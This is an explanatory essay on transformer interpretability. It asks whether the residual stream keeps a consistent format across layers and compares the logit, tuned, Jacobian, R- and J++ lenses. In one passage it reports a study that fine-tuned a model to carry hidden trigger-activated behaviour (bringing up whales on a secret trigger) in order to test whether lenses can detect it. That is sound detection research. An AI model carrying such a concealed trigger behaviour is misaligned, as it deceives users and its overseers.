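# Is the residual stream a consistent workspace across layers?

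## The residual stream and what "consistent" could mean

The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer language model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word) in its input. Each layer adds something to this vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector. Almost all large language models are transformers, and they have many layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96.

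Researchers can often read a recognisable word out of the residual stream well before the last layer. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, "Paris" might be readable two thirds of the way through the model. The conclusion that the model has found its answer by then and carries it to the end combines several claims, and separating them requires knowing how the residual stream vector is computed.

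### From tokens to a prediction

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. All embeddings in a model have the same width, a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the textbook version, in which the model also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The result is the initial residual stream, one vector per position. Each layer then updates all these vectors in two steps.

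The first step, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the last position of the Eiffel prompt, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position so far, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. If the weight on "Tower" is high, most of the output comes from the value at that position. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind chatbots, no position can attend to later ones. Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

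A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows attention and handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four for every dimension of the stream.

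Both steps work on a normalised copy of the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while a common variant, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square. Learned scaling factors aside, each step therefore receives an input of roughly standard size, however large the stream itself has become. Yang and colleagues call this arrangement, "pre-norm", the current standard. (The original transformer normalised after each addition instead.)

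After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

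### A sum of everything the layers have written

Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for what the layer computes. The update, in the form that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives, is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})),$$

or $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ for short, with the normalisation counted as part of the layer. Strictly speaking a layer makes two additions, since the MLP works on the stream after attention has already changed it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, take the two together as the layer's write, $\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$. Applying the update over and over from the embedding $h_0$ gives

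$$h_L = h_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L.$$

*Depth Memory* (2026) also writes the stream as the sum of the embedding and every layer's output, each with a weight of one. The architecture makes each layer add to its input, whereas layers in a network without residual connections replace theirs.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this sum to describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. This description has shaped much later work. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix that responds to some directions and not others, and "writes" by adding its output back. The product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix measures how much of the earlier write the later layer picks up, even with dozens of layers in between.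 Heads are narrow, often 64 dimensions wide, so two of them can write into separate subspaces without interfering. What a layer writes stays in place until another layer deletes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* accordingly describes the stream as a shared memory that encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and accumulates computed information from there.

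The same 2021 paper also contains reasons for caution. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, so different contents have to share directions. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by reading content and writing its negative. The stream's individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If there is a consistent format, it consists of directions that the trained weights of different layers happen to share. Finally, the paper mostly ignores normalisation, on the grounds that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that scaling matters in a deep model.

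Additivity alone does not guarantee that a vector in the middle of the model means what the same vector would mean at the end. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, considers a researcher who adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some middle layer. Every later layer then gets a different input and, being non-linear, writes something different, so the final vector is not simply the old one plus $v$. The note adds that even a network without residual connections satisfies a sum of this kind, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on all the others. Training may still produce layers that share directions, and the note grants that residual connections probably make this easier to learn, but whether a trained model's layers do share directions has to be measured.

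Some of the newest models do not simply add each layer's output to a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream into several parallel ones and mixes them at each layer. Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) retrieves earlier layers' outputs selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly". Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, so findings about the ordinary design do not automatically apply to these models.

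### The tidy version

Theorists sometimes set a transformer's weights by hand to prove what it can compute, and the residual streams of these transformers are much better organised. Yang and colleagues explain that when width is no concern, each layer typically adds only to components that still hold zero. The transformer then resembles a straight-line program, because each layer sets one or more components that never change again, and every later layer can read all the earlier results. For example, *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, uses a 14-dimensional stream to compute what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Twelve dimensions hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one receives the answer. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) gets a similar layout through training, by forcing each module to write its new variable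 to a dedicated address.

A stream like that is a consistent workspace by construction, but ordinary training does not enforce this consistency. In the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhang and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input and output tend to reinforce directions already present in the stream, whereas middle layers write more at right angles to the existing content or against it. A straight-line program would not need to write against existing content. Even hand-built constructions lose the write-once property when the model loops through the same layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that leftovers from one pass can interfere with the next unless the construction resets them to zero.

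*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests "Ledger Residuals", a design that builds some of this discipline into the architecture by splitting the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, but they can only append to a commitment stream. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only the commitment stream. An ordinary residual stream serves both purposes, and nothing marks which of its contents are provisional.

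### Paris and Rome

A small example shows how a layer's addition can remain in the sum but lose its effect on the prediction. The stream has three coordinates: one for the direction that favours "Paris", one for "Rome", and one for everything else. For simplicity, normalisation just divides the vector by its length, and the unembedding multiplies the first two coordinates by 10 to get the scores. A layer has just added 3 in the Paris direction, and the stream is now (3, 0, 4). Its length is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the scores are 6 for Paris and 0 for Rome. If these are the only two candidates, softmax gives Paris 99.8%. The table shows how each of three possible additions by later layers would change this result.

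| Later layers add | Stream | Length | Paris score | Rome score | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 6.0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| 4 in the Rome direction | (3, 4, 4) | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 17% |
| −3 in the Paris direction | (0, 0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 of other content | (3, 0, 40) | 40.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 68% |

When Rome outscores Paris, the Paris content is intact. Its coordinate is still 3, and a later layer could pick it up.

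Writing the opposite value, −3, leaves nothing for later layers to read. Both the +3 and the −3 remain as terms of the sum, but the vector is the same as it would have been without either. Exact cancellation is hard because the cancelling layer receives only the normalised 0.6 and, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, cannot determine the size of the stream it is writing to. Trained models still get fairly close. In the four-layer model GELU-4L, six attention heads together erase about 90.7% of what one earlier head wrote, according to *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023).

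Dilution is less obvious because no layer has touched the Paris coordinate, and Paris still ranks above Rome, since normalisation shrinks both coordinates by the same factor. But the lead has fallen from 6 points to 0.7. A write towards Rome less than a tenth of the stream's length would now put Rome ahead, whereas before it would have had to be more than half the stream's length. Later layers also get a weaker signal, because the Paris component of their normalised input is 0.07 instead of 0.6. A neuron that fires when this component exceeds 0.3 no longer does.

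The 36 is an exaggeration for a single step, but the stream does tend to grow, because adding vectors makes the total longer unless the additions systematically point against what is already there. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports near-exponential growth of the stream in a pre-norm model, and argues that deeper layers have to learn larger and larger outputs to contribute meaningfully. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, a write that no later layer renewed would shrink, relative to the stream, to about a seventh of its original size over 40 layers. *Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026) calls this problem "PreNorm dilution" and offers the selective retrieval in Kimi K3 as a remedy.

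### Probes, ablation and patching

Finding "Paris" in a vector does not show whether the model uses that information. Researchers mostly rely on three techniques to find out more.

A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the property is decodable, but the model may not use it.

Ablation means removing a component's output or part of the stream and measuring how the model's predictions change. The crudest method is to set the removed values to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, favours substituting values from another input, which keeps the model closer to its usual states.

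Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the Eiffel prompt as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the target. If the model then completes the target prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied vector was sufficient to produce that answer in that context. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a vector is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

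Peng and colleagues used such an intervention to find a difference between two of the four streams in their model, which looked fairly similar by a standard measure of how alike two sets of representations are. They zeroed both streams and then restored one at a time. Restoring one undid 82% of the disturbance to the model's predictions on average, while restoring the other undid only 67%.

### Five questions

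"Consistent" can mean several things for a stream like this, and it is better to ask about them separately.

- Do the layers share one format? If a direction stands for "Paris" at layer 20, it may or may not stand for "Paris" at layer 40. A layer can read the content from one direction and write it out in another, and then a fixed method of translating intermediate vectors into words (researchers call such a method a lens) would work at some depths and return noise at others.
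- Do later layers use the content? A probe might find "Paris" in a vector to which no later layer responds. Settling this takes an intervention.
- Does the readout change? The top-ranked word partway through may differ from the final one, as when Rome outscores Paris.
- Does the content last? This is about the content itself and not its rank. The 3 in the Paris direction survives the write towards Rome, and it does not survive the −3.
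- Is it a belief? To say that the model "believes" the tower is in Paris, or has "made up its mind", is to claim more than that a word is present in a vector.

The same vector can be consistent in one sense and not in another. Suppose a layer reads the 3 in the Paris direction and writes "French" somewhere else, and a later layer then cancels the 3. The model has used the Paris content, but the content has not lasted. If the content instead stays in the stream to the end, but in a direction that the lens does not translate correctly, then it lasts, and later layers may use it, but it never appears in a readout. Whether any of this amounts to a belief depends partly on what we require of a belief, which we can't settle by probing or patching.

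## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Whether "Paris" is decodable from a residual stream vector depends on the decoder. If any decoder is allowed, the answer is decodable before the first layer runs, because the embeddings identify every token of the prompt and the model's own layers can compute the answer from them. Finding an answer at layer 20 is only interesting if the decoder is too simple to compute the answer itself. In practice, "decodable" therefore means recoverable by some simple map, usually a linear one that stays the same for every prompt, and one such map can recover the answer from a vector when another does not.

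Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) compared several decoders on models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a picture and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. Probes that received only the final scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly recovered things that affect the answer, such as how much noise they had added to the picture. Probes that received a tuned lens's scores for those two words at every layer recovered much of what the full stream contained.

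A lens is a decoder that usually returns scores for the whole vocabulary. There are now many variants, which mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, arranges in a family tree. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all have the form

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own unembedding matrix and norm its own final normalisation. They differ only in the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$.

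| Lens | $A_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | Origin of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | 0 | no fitting |
| Tuned lens | learned | learned | training to match the model's final distribution |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell$ | 0 | average derivative of the final states |

### The logit lens

The final residual stream is the intermediate one plus everything that later layers write, so the model's real output scores are

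$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + \Delta_{\ell+1} + \dots + \Delta_L).$$

The logit lens sets all later writes to zero, which leaves $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the readouts moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

Using the unembedding matrix to read a prediction from an intermediate layer assumes that the layer already stores a word along the direction that the matrix responds to. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to do this.

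*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports cases where the assumption fails. On a sample passage, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token at that position.

Readouts can be biased even when they look sensible. Over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each word the same average probability as the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages (zero if they are identical) is 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by 0.0068 bits. Someone who knew the bias could predict much of the readout's change over the remaining layers without seeing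 the prompt.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. Later layers' writes are not zero on average, so removing them leaves a vector unlike those the unembedding normally receives. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens addresses the first problem with an offset $b_\ell$ that substitutes for the average of the missing writes, and the second with a matrix $A_\ell$ that converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer.

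Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text, with the model frozen, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's output. This takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens's readouts are much less biased than the logit lens's and predict the next token better at every depth. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct answer, it gains nothing from learning facts that the model has not learned.

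But the target rewards the map for predicting the final answer from any clue in $h_\ell$, even if the model has not reached the answer yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic) reports that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output instead of showing the step.

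Simple addition is enough for a linear map to do this. Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and suppose that at some layer the last position's vector contains one direction for Texas and one for "a capital comes next", but nothing for Austin. A fitted map might convert the two directions into scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Texas | Austin | Houston | Paris |
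|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the Texas direction | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| from the "capital" direction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| total | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The lens ranks Austin first although no layer has retrieved it. Training pushes the lens's map towards scores like these because the model's final distribution on such prompts puts Austin first. Anyone who took the readout at face value would wrongly conclude that the model had its answer at this layer, when the lens had supplied the last step.

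### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a map based on what a vector causes. Add a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For small $\delta$ the shift is approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

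The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes with coordinate $j$ of the intermediate state.

The Jacobian is different for every prompt and position. A single one mixes the model's general tendency to put some content into words with the specific use it is making of that content at the moment. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

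$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The top words are those that the vector would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to output, now or later. The lens only needs to be fitted once. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, fitting takes one forward pass for each prompt and as many backward passes as the stream has dimensions. After that, each reading takes a single matrix multiplication.

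The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell = I$. Since $h_L = h_\ell + \Delta_{\ell+1} + \dots + \Delta_L$, the derivative at the same position is

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k>\ell} \frac{\partial \Delta_k}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The identity matrix comes from the residual connection, which carries the vector upwards unchanged, and the sum is the later layers' response to that vector. The logit lens leaves out this response, along with any effect on later positions. Near the end of the model, few layers remain to respond, so the logit lens and the J-lens agree closely. They diverge in earlier layers, where the J-lens returns interpretable words at depths where the logit lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens quite useful and say it captures much of the same structure, a little less reliably.

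Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer, namely its row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors may be able to produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the **J-space** at a layer as the set of combinations of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. For example, in a two-dimensional stream with three J-lens vectors and a limit of one vector at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. The J-space component of a state is the nearest point in this set. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's states.

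### What the average leaves out

Some limits follow from how the J-lens is built. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no J-lens vector, although extensions of the method can handle some such concepts. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The lens also applies a derivative, which describes small changes, to an entire state.

Averaging has subtler effects. Suppose a neuron responds to a direction with slope 1 in half of all contexts and is switched off in the rest. The average slope is 0.5, which is not the slope in any context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make the general version of this point, and show for four open models that the average Jacobian can look unlike the individual ones. They then work out what survives the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one,

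$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on a final state, $\rho_\tau$ the fraction that survives averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ the fraction that survives averaging over contexts. If a direction's effect has an average size of 2, but half of it cancels across positions and nine tenths of the rest cancels across contexts, the effect through the lens is 0.1. The J-lens thus gives more weight to what Ostrow and colleagues call coherent features, whose effects grow with depth, stay steady from token to token, and are the same in different contexts. A document's topic is steady in this way, unlike the type of the current word. Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants of the lens that pick out faster-changing features, and demonstrate them on a toy task. The formula does not include how much of the variance a direction explains,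 so the J-space's small share of the variance does not show that its content is unimportant.

The J-lens can therefore miss a direction with large effects. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a likely case in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. At the token for a country, the J-lens ranks that country first or second from layer 1 onwards, even though the early layers are supposedly noisy. But at layer 4, words from the paper's antonym and translation prompts rank only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses rank worse ("flat" has 24, "decorative" has one). Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because a name does much the same thing in every context, while an ambiguous word does not until the context has settled its sense.

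In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the J-lens as an averaged "first-order causal transfer operator" and ask when it is legitimate to apply it to a whole state. They show that if the states at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution, $J_\ell$ would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of later final states from $h_\ell$. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for some deviation by deriving one error term for non-Gaussian states and another for the model's non-linearity. In Qwen3-8B, both terms are smaller in layers closer to the output, which would help to explain why the lens fails in early layers.

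If the Gaussian result were roughly true, the J-lens would be a kind of regression, similar to the tuned lens. But the derivation treats the final state as a function of $h_\ell$ alone, when it also depends on the vectors at other positions. A regression on $h_\ell$ includes any contribution from those positions that is correlated with $h_\ell$, while a derivative holds the other positions fixed. This may partly explain why the tuned lens skips ahead more.

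### Better estimates of the same matrix

Several groups have tried to reduce the noise in $J_\ell$ while keeping one matrix per layer. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few hub positions that affect, or are affected by, many positions. Using only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens much better at returning correct intermediate concepts.

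*R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) changes the backward pass to reduce the errors that accumulate as derivatives pass down through the layers. The R-lens treats some troublesome quantities, such as the denominator in each normalisation, as constants. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it returns "Japan" at the "sushi" token by layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't until layer 14. At the "Jordan" token in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens returns "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. The improvement grows with model size and is absent in the smallest models tested.

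The R-lens post concludes that early layers contain the kind of content the J-lens looks for. Its evidence shows that some of the early noise comes from the J-lens itself, but it is weaker evidence that "Japan" is present at layer 2. The matrix stands in for all the later layers, so if those layers usually turn "sushi" into "Japan", a good estimate of the matrix will do the same to a vector that encodes only "sushi". The post also reports that removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept damages the model's answers more than removing the J-lens direction does. However, we would expect damage whether or not the concept is already present, because the direction is by construction one that later layers turn into the concept.

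The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe, adopts the R-lens's backward pass and also sorts the positions. At each layer it groups the activations into clusters (eight, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues), averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ come from tasks with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should return "heart". In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. A final filter removes spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

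The method now depends partly on what the researchers think the intermediate step should be. I would worry about this more if the fit had more parameters, but it has only eight per layer, which leaves little room to store particular answers. A tuned lens for a 2,560-dimensional stream has over 6.5 million per layer.

Petrowitsch and colleagues independently tested the lenses on a different task. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales whenever a secret trigger appears, and decoded the directions in which the weights had changed. For the whale model, the best whale-related word ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++ lens. The J++ lens beat the logit lens in all 12 of their settings. The J-lens often helped within a single layer but raised the same unrelated words at many layers, which worsened its combined ranking.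 When they decoded differences in activations instead of weights, both newer lenses gave mixed results.

The original J-lens may also work less well on some models. The blog post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to replicate it on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

### A prompt on which the lenses disagree

*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, gives a 0.8-billion-parameter model the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). The natural next word is "automne". About 16 or 17 layers in, the J-lens ranks the English words "season" and "summer" near the top of the vocabulary. The logit lens ranks neither word in its top 998 at those depths.

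The lenses can disagree this sharply because they score the same word along different directions. The logit lens scores "summer" by the dot product of the normalised state with the word's row of the unembedding matrix, $u$. The J-lens effectively uses $J_\ell^\top u$, the direction that later layers on average turn into $u$. Zahedi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two directions for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. It averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. A state can therefore have a large component along one direction and almost none along the other.

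The J-lens decodes "summer" from this vector. The logit lens does not, which shows only that the word is not yet in output format. The J-lens result means that the vector contains something later layers tend to turn into "summer", which could be the concept itself or a French precursor of it. The tutorial did not run a tuned lens on this prompt. The tuned lens's training target would pull its readout towards "automne". If "automne" ranked first, the same vector would appear to contain the question's topic under the J-lens and the question's answer under the tuned lens.

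### "What the model would say if it stopped here"

Researchers often describe a lens readout as the model's prediction assuming that nothing more is added to the stream. Zahedi and colleagues say this of lenses in general, and Fedzechkina and colleagues say it of the logit lens.

The logit lens can be described as showing what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. This is correct as arithmetic, because if every later layer wrote zero, the readout would be the output. But training scored only the last layer's output, and it adjusted the unembedding to states that include the later writes. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on the average of those writes as a constant correction. If BLOOM stopped halfway, it would often repeat the token it had just received, which tells us little about what it had computed by then. Some researchers train models to make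 predictions at intermediate layers, and the description fits those models much better.

A tuned lens passes the state at an intermediate layer through an extra component trained to predict the model's final output, rather than simply stopping the model there. The invented Austin example shows how much of the answer this component could contribute.

The J-lens replaces the remaining layers with a linear approximation of their average effect, so its readout is closer to what the model would output if it continued processing in a typical context. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how a state influences outputs.

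One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples shows the difference clearly. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens readout goes from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and in the final layers to "edly". On the stopping interpretation, the model would have written "crookseven" if it had halted a few layers early. Much more likely, the lens picked up a calculation running alongside the copying. Counting changes in the top word would treat the moves from "nine" to "seven" and from "seven" to "edly" as revisions, even though nine is a correct intermediate result and the prediction for the next token may never have been a number.

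## Whether layers share one format

A transformer's architecture guarantees that every layer writes to the same vector space, and that what a layer writes keeps its direction until a later layer changes it.

Whether a concept has the same direction at every depth of a trained model is an empirical question. Layers can move "Paris" from one direction to another, and two layers that both retrieve it can write it along different directions from the start.

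### Iterative inference

One reason to expect a shared format is the view that each layer makes a small improvement to a running prediction, which researchers call iterative inference. Jastrzębski and colleagues developed it in 2017 for image classifiers with residual connections, and Belrose and colleagues applied the argument to transformers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) that results from applying the model's final classifier to a state $h$. If each layer writes little, the final loss is approximately the loss at layer $i$ plus one term for each later layer:

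$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{\ell=i+1}^{L} \left\langle \Delta_\ell,\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\ell-1}} \right\rangle.$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the final loss, so it should tend to make each layer move the stream against the gradient.

Belrose and colleagues found that at every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between the layer's write and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is far more than chance would produce, since only 5% of pairs of random vectors of the same dimension had a similarity below −0.0006.

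At a cosine of −0.05, a write of length 10 would move the stream 0.5 against the gradient and 9.99 at right angles to it. To first order, the part at right angles does not change the loss. So the layers do adjust a shared prediction slightly, but most of what they write is not part of that adjustment.

Belrose and colleagues also deleted each of the model's 32 layers, one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely changed the model's performance. If each layer needed its input in a format that only the layer before it produced, these deletions should have done serious damage. Neighbouring layers must therefore use similar formats, at least for whatever matters most to next-token prediction. The result is much weaker evidence that layers 20 apart share a format.

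### Applying one lens at every layer

The tuned lens predicts the next token better at later layers, but this doesn't show that the layers gradually refine one prediction, because any deep network should show the same pattern. Suppose an image classifier detects lines in its early layers, then circles, then eyes and finally faces. Faces are a better clue to what the image shows than lines are, so a probe trained separately for each layer would improve with depth, even though the layers share neither a format nor a running prediction. If the layers did share a format, a single lens would work at every layer.

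Belrose and colleagues ran a version of this test on Pythia 12B. They applied the tuned lens for one layer to the states of another and recorded how much worse its predictions became. The predictions worsened only slightly between neighbouring layers and tended to worsen more with distance. The effect also depended on the direction of transfer. From layer 5 on, the states contain two dimensions with extremely high variance, and lenses trained on those layers did worse on the layers before layer 5 than lenses trained on the earlier layers did on the later ones.

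The penalties tend to be higher when the states' covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together, are less similar (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity is −0.78). With the two extreme dimensions removed, the covariance changes gradually with depth, though in the models Belrose and colleagues examined, it often changes sharply at the final layer.

Covariance drift does not require concepts to change direction, however. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, one for "Paris" and one for other content, which vary independently. At layer 10 their variances are 4 and 1. By layer 20 the layers have written a lot of other content, and the variances are 4 and 16. The similarity measure that Belrose and colleagues use, a cosine between the two covariance matrices, gives

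$$\frac{4\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 16}{\sqrt{4^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{4^2+16^2}} \approx 0.47,$$

although the Paris direction has not moved. The transfer test is more informative because it checks whether a fixed map still works, but it only covers content that helps to predict the next token.

Some models may come closer to a single format than others. The logit lens, the simplest fixed lens, works surprisingly well in GPT-2 small. According to *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, it gives the model's eventual top prediction a median rank between 1 and 43 at all 11 layers tested. Part of this success comes from a built-in preference for common words. Subtracting that preference worsened the median rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910.

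### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains the most detailed layer-by-layer analysis. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens (J-lens) at 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, they measured the similarity between the J-lens vectors for every pair of words, such as "France" and "Spain" or "France" and "bread". They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how well these tables of similarities agree between layers.

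The layers fall into three blocks, which Gurnee and colleagues call "sensory" (roughly the first third of the model), "workspace" (a long middle block) and "motor" (a small block at the end). They place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Four other measures change at similar depths.

| Measure | Early layers | Middle band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
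| Excess kurtosis of the lens's scores | near zero | rises | falls |
| Autocorrelation of the top word across positions | near chance | peaks | falls back towards chance |
| Dimensions that the lens vectors span | few | most of the stream | more still |

Excess kurtosis shows whether a few scores stand out from the rest. It is zero if the scores follow a bell curve, and about 22 if 10 words out of 1,000 score ten standard deviations above the others. Autocorrelation shows whether the same word keeps the top score from one token of the text to the next, as we would expect if the lens were picking up a topic and not just the current word. In the last layers the readout becomes mostly a prediction of the next token, so it changes with every position.

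CKA ignores rotations, as Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) note in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. If every J-lens vector turned by 90 degrees between two layers and the angles between the vectors stayed the same, the CKA score would still be perfect. The middle block therefore shows that words keep the same arrangement relative to one another, but not that the vector for "France" points the same way at 40% depth as at 90%.

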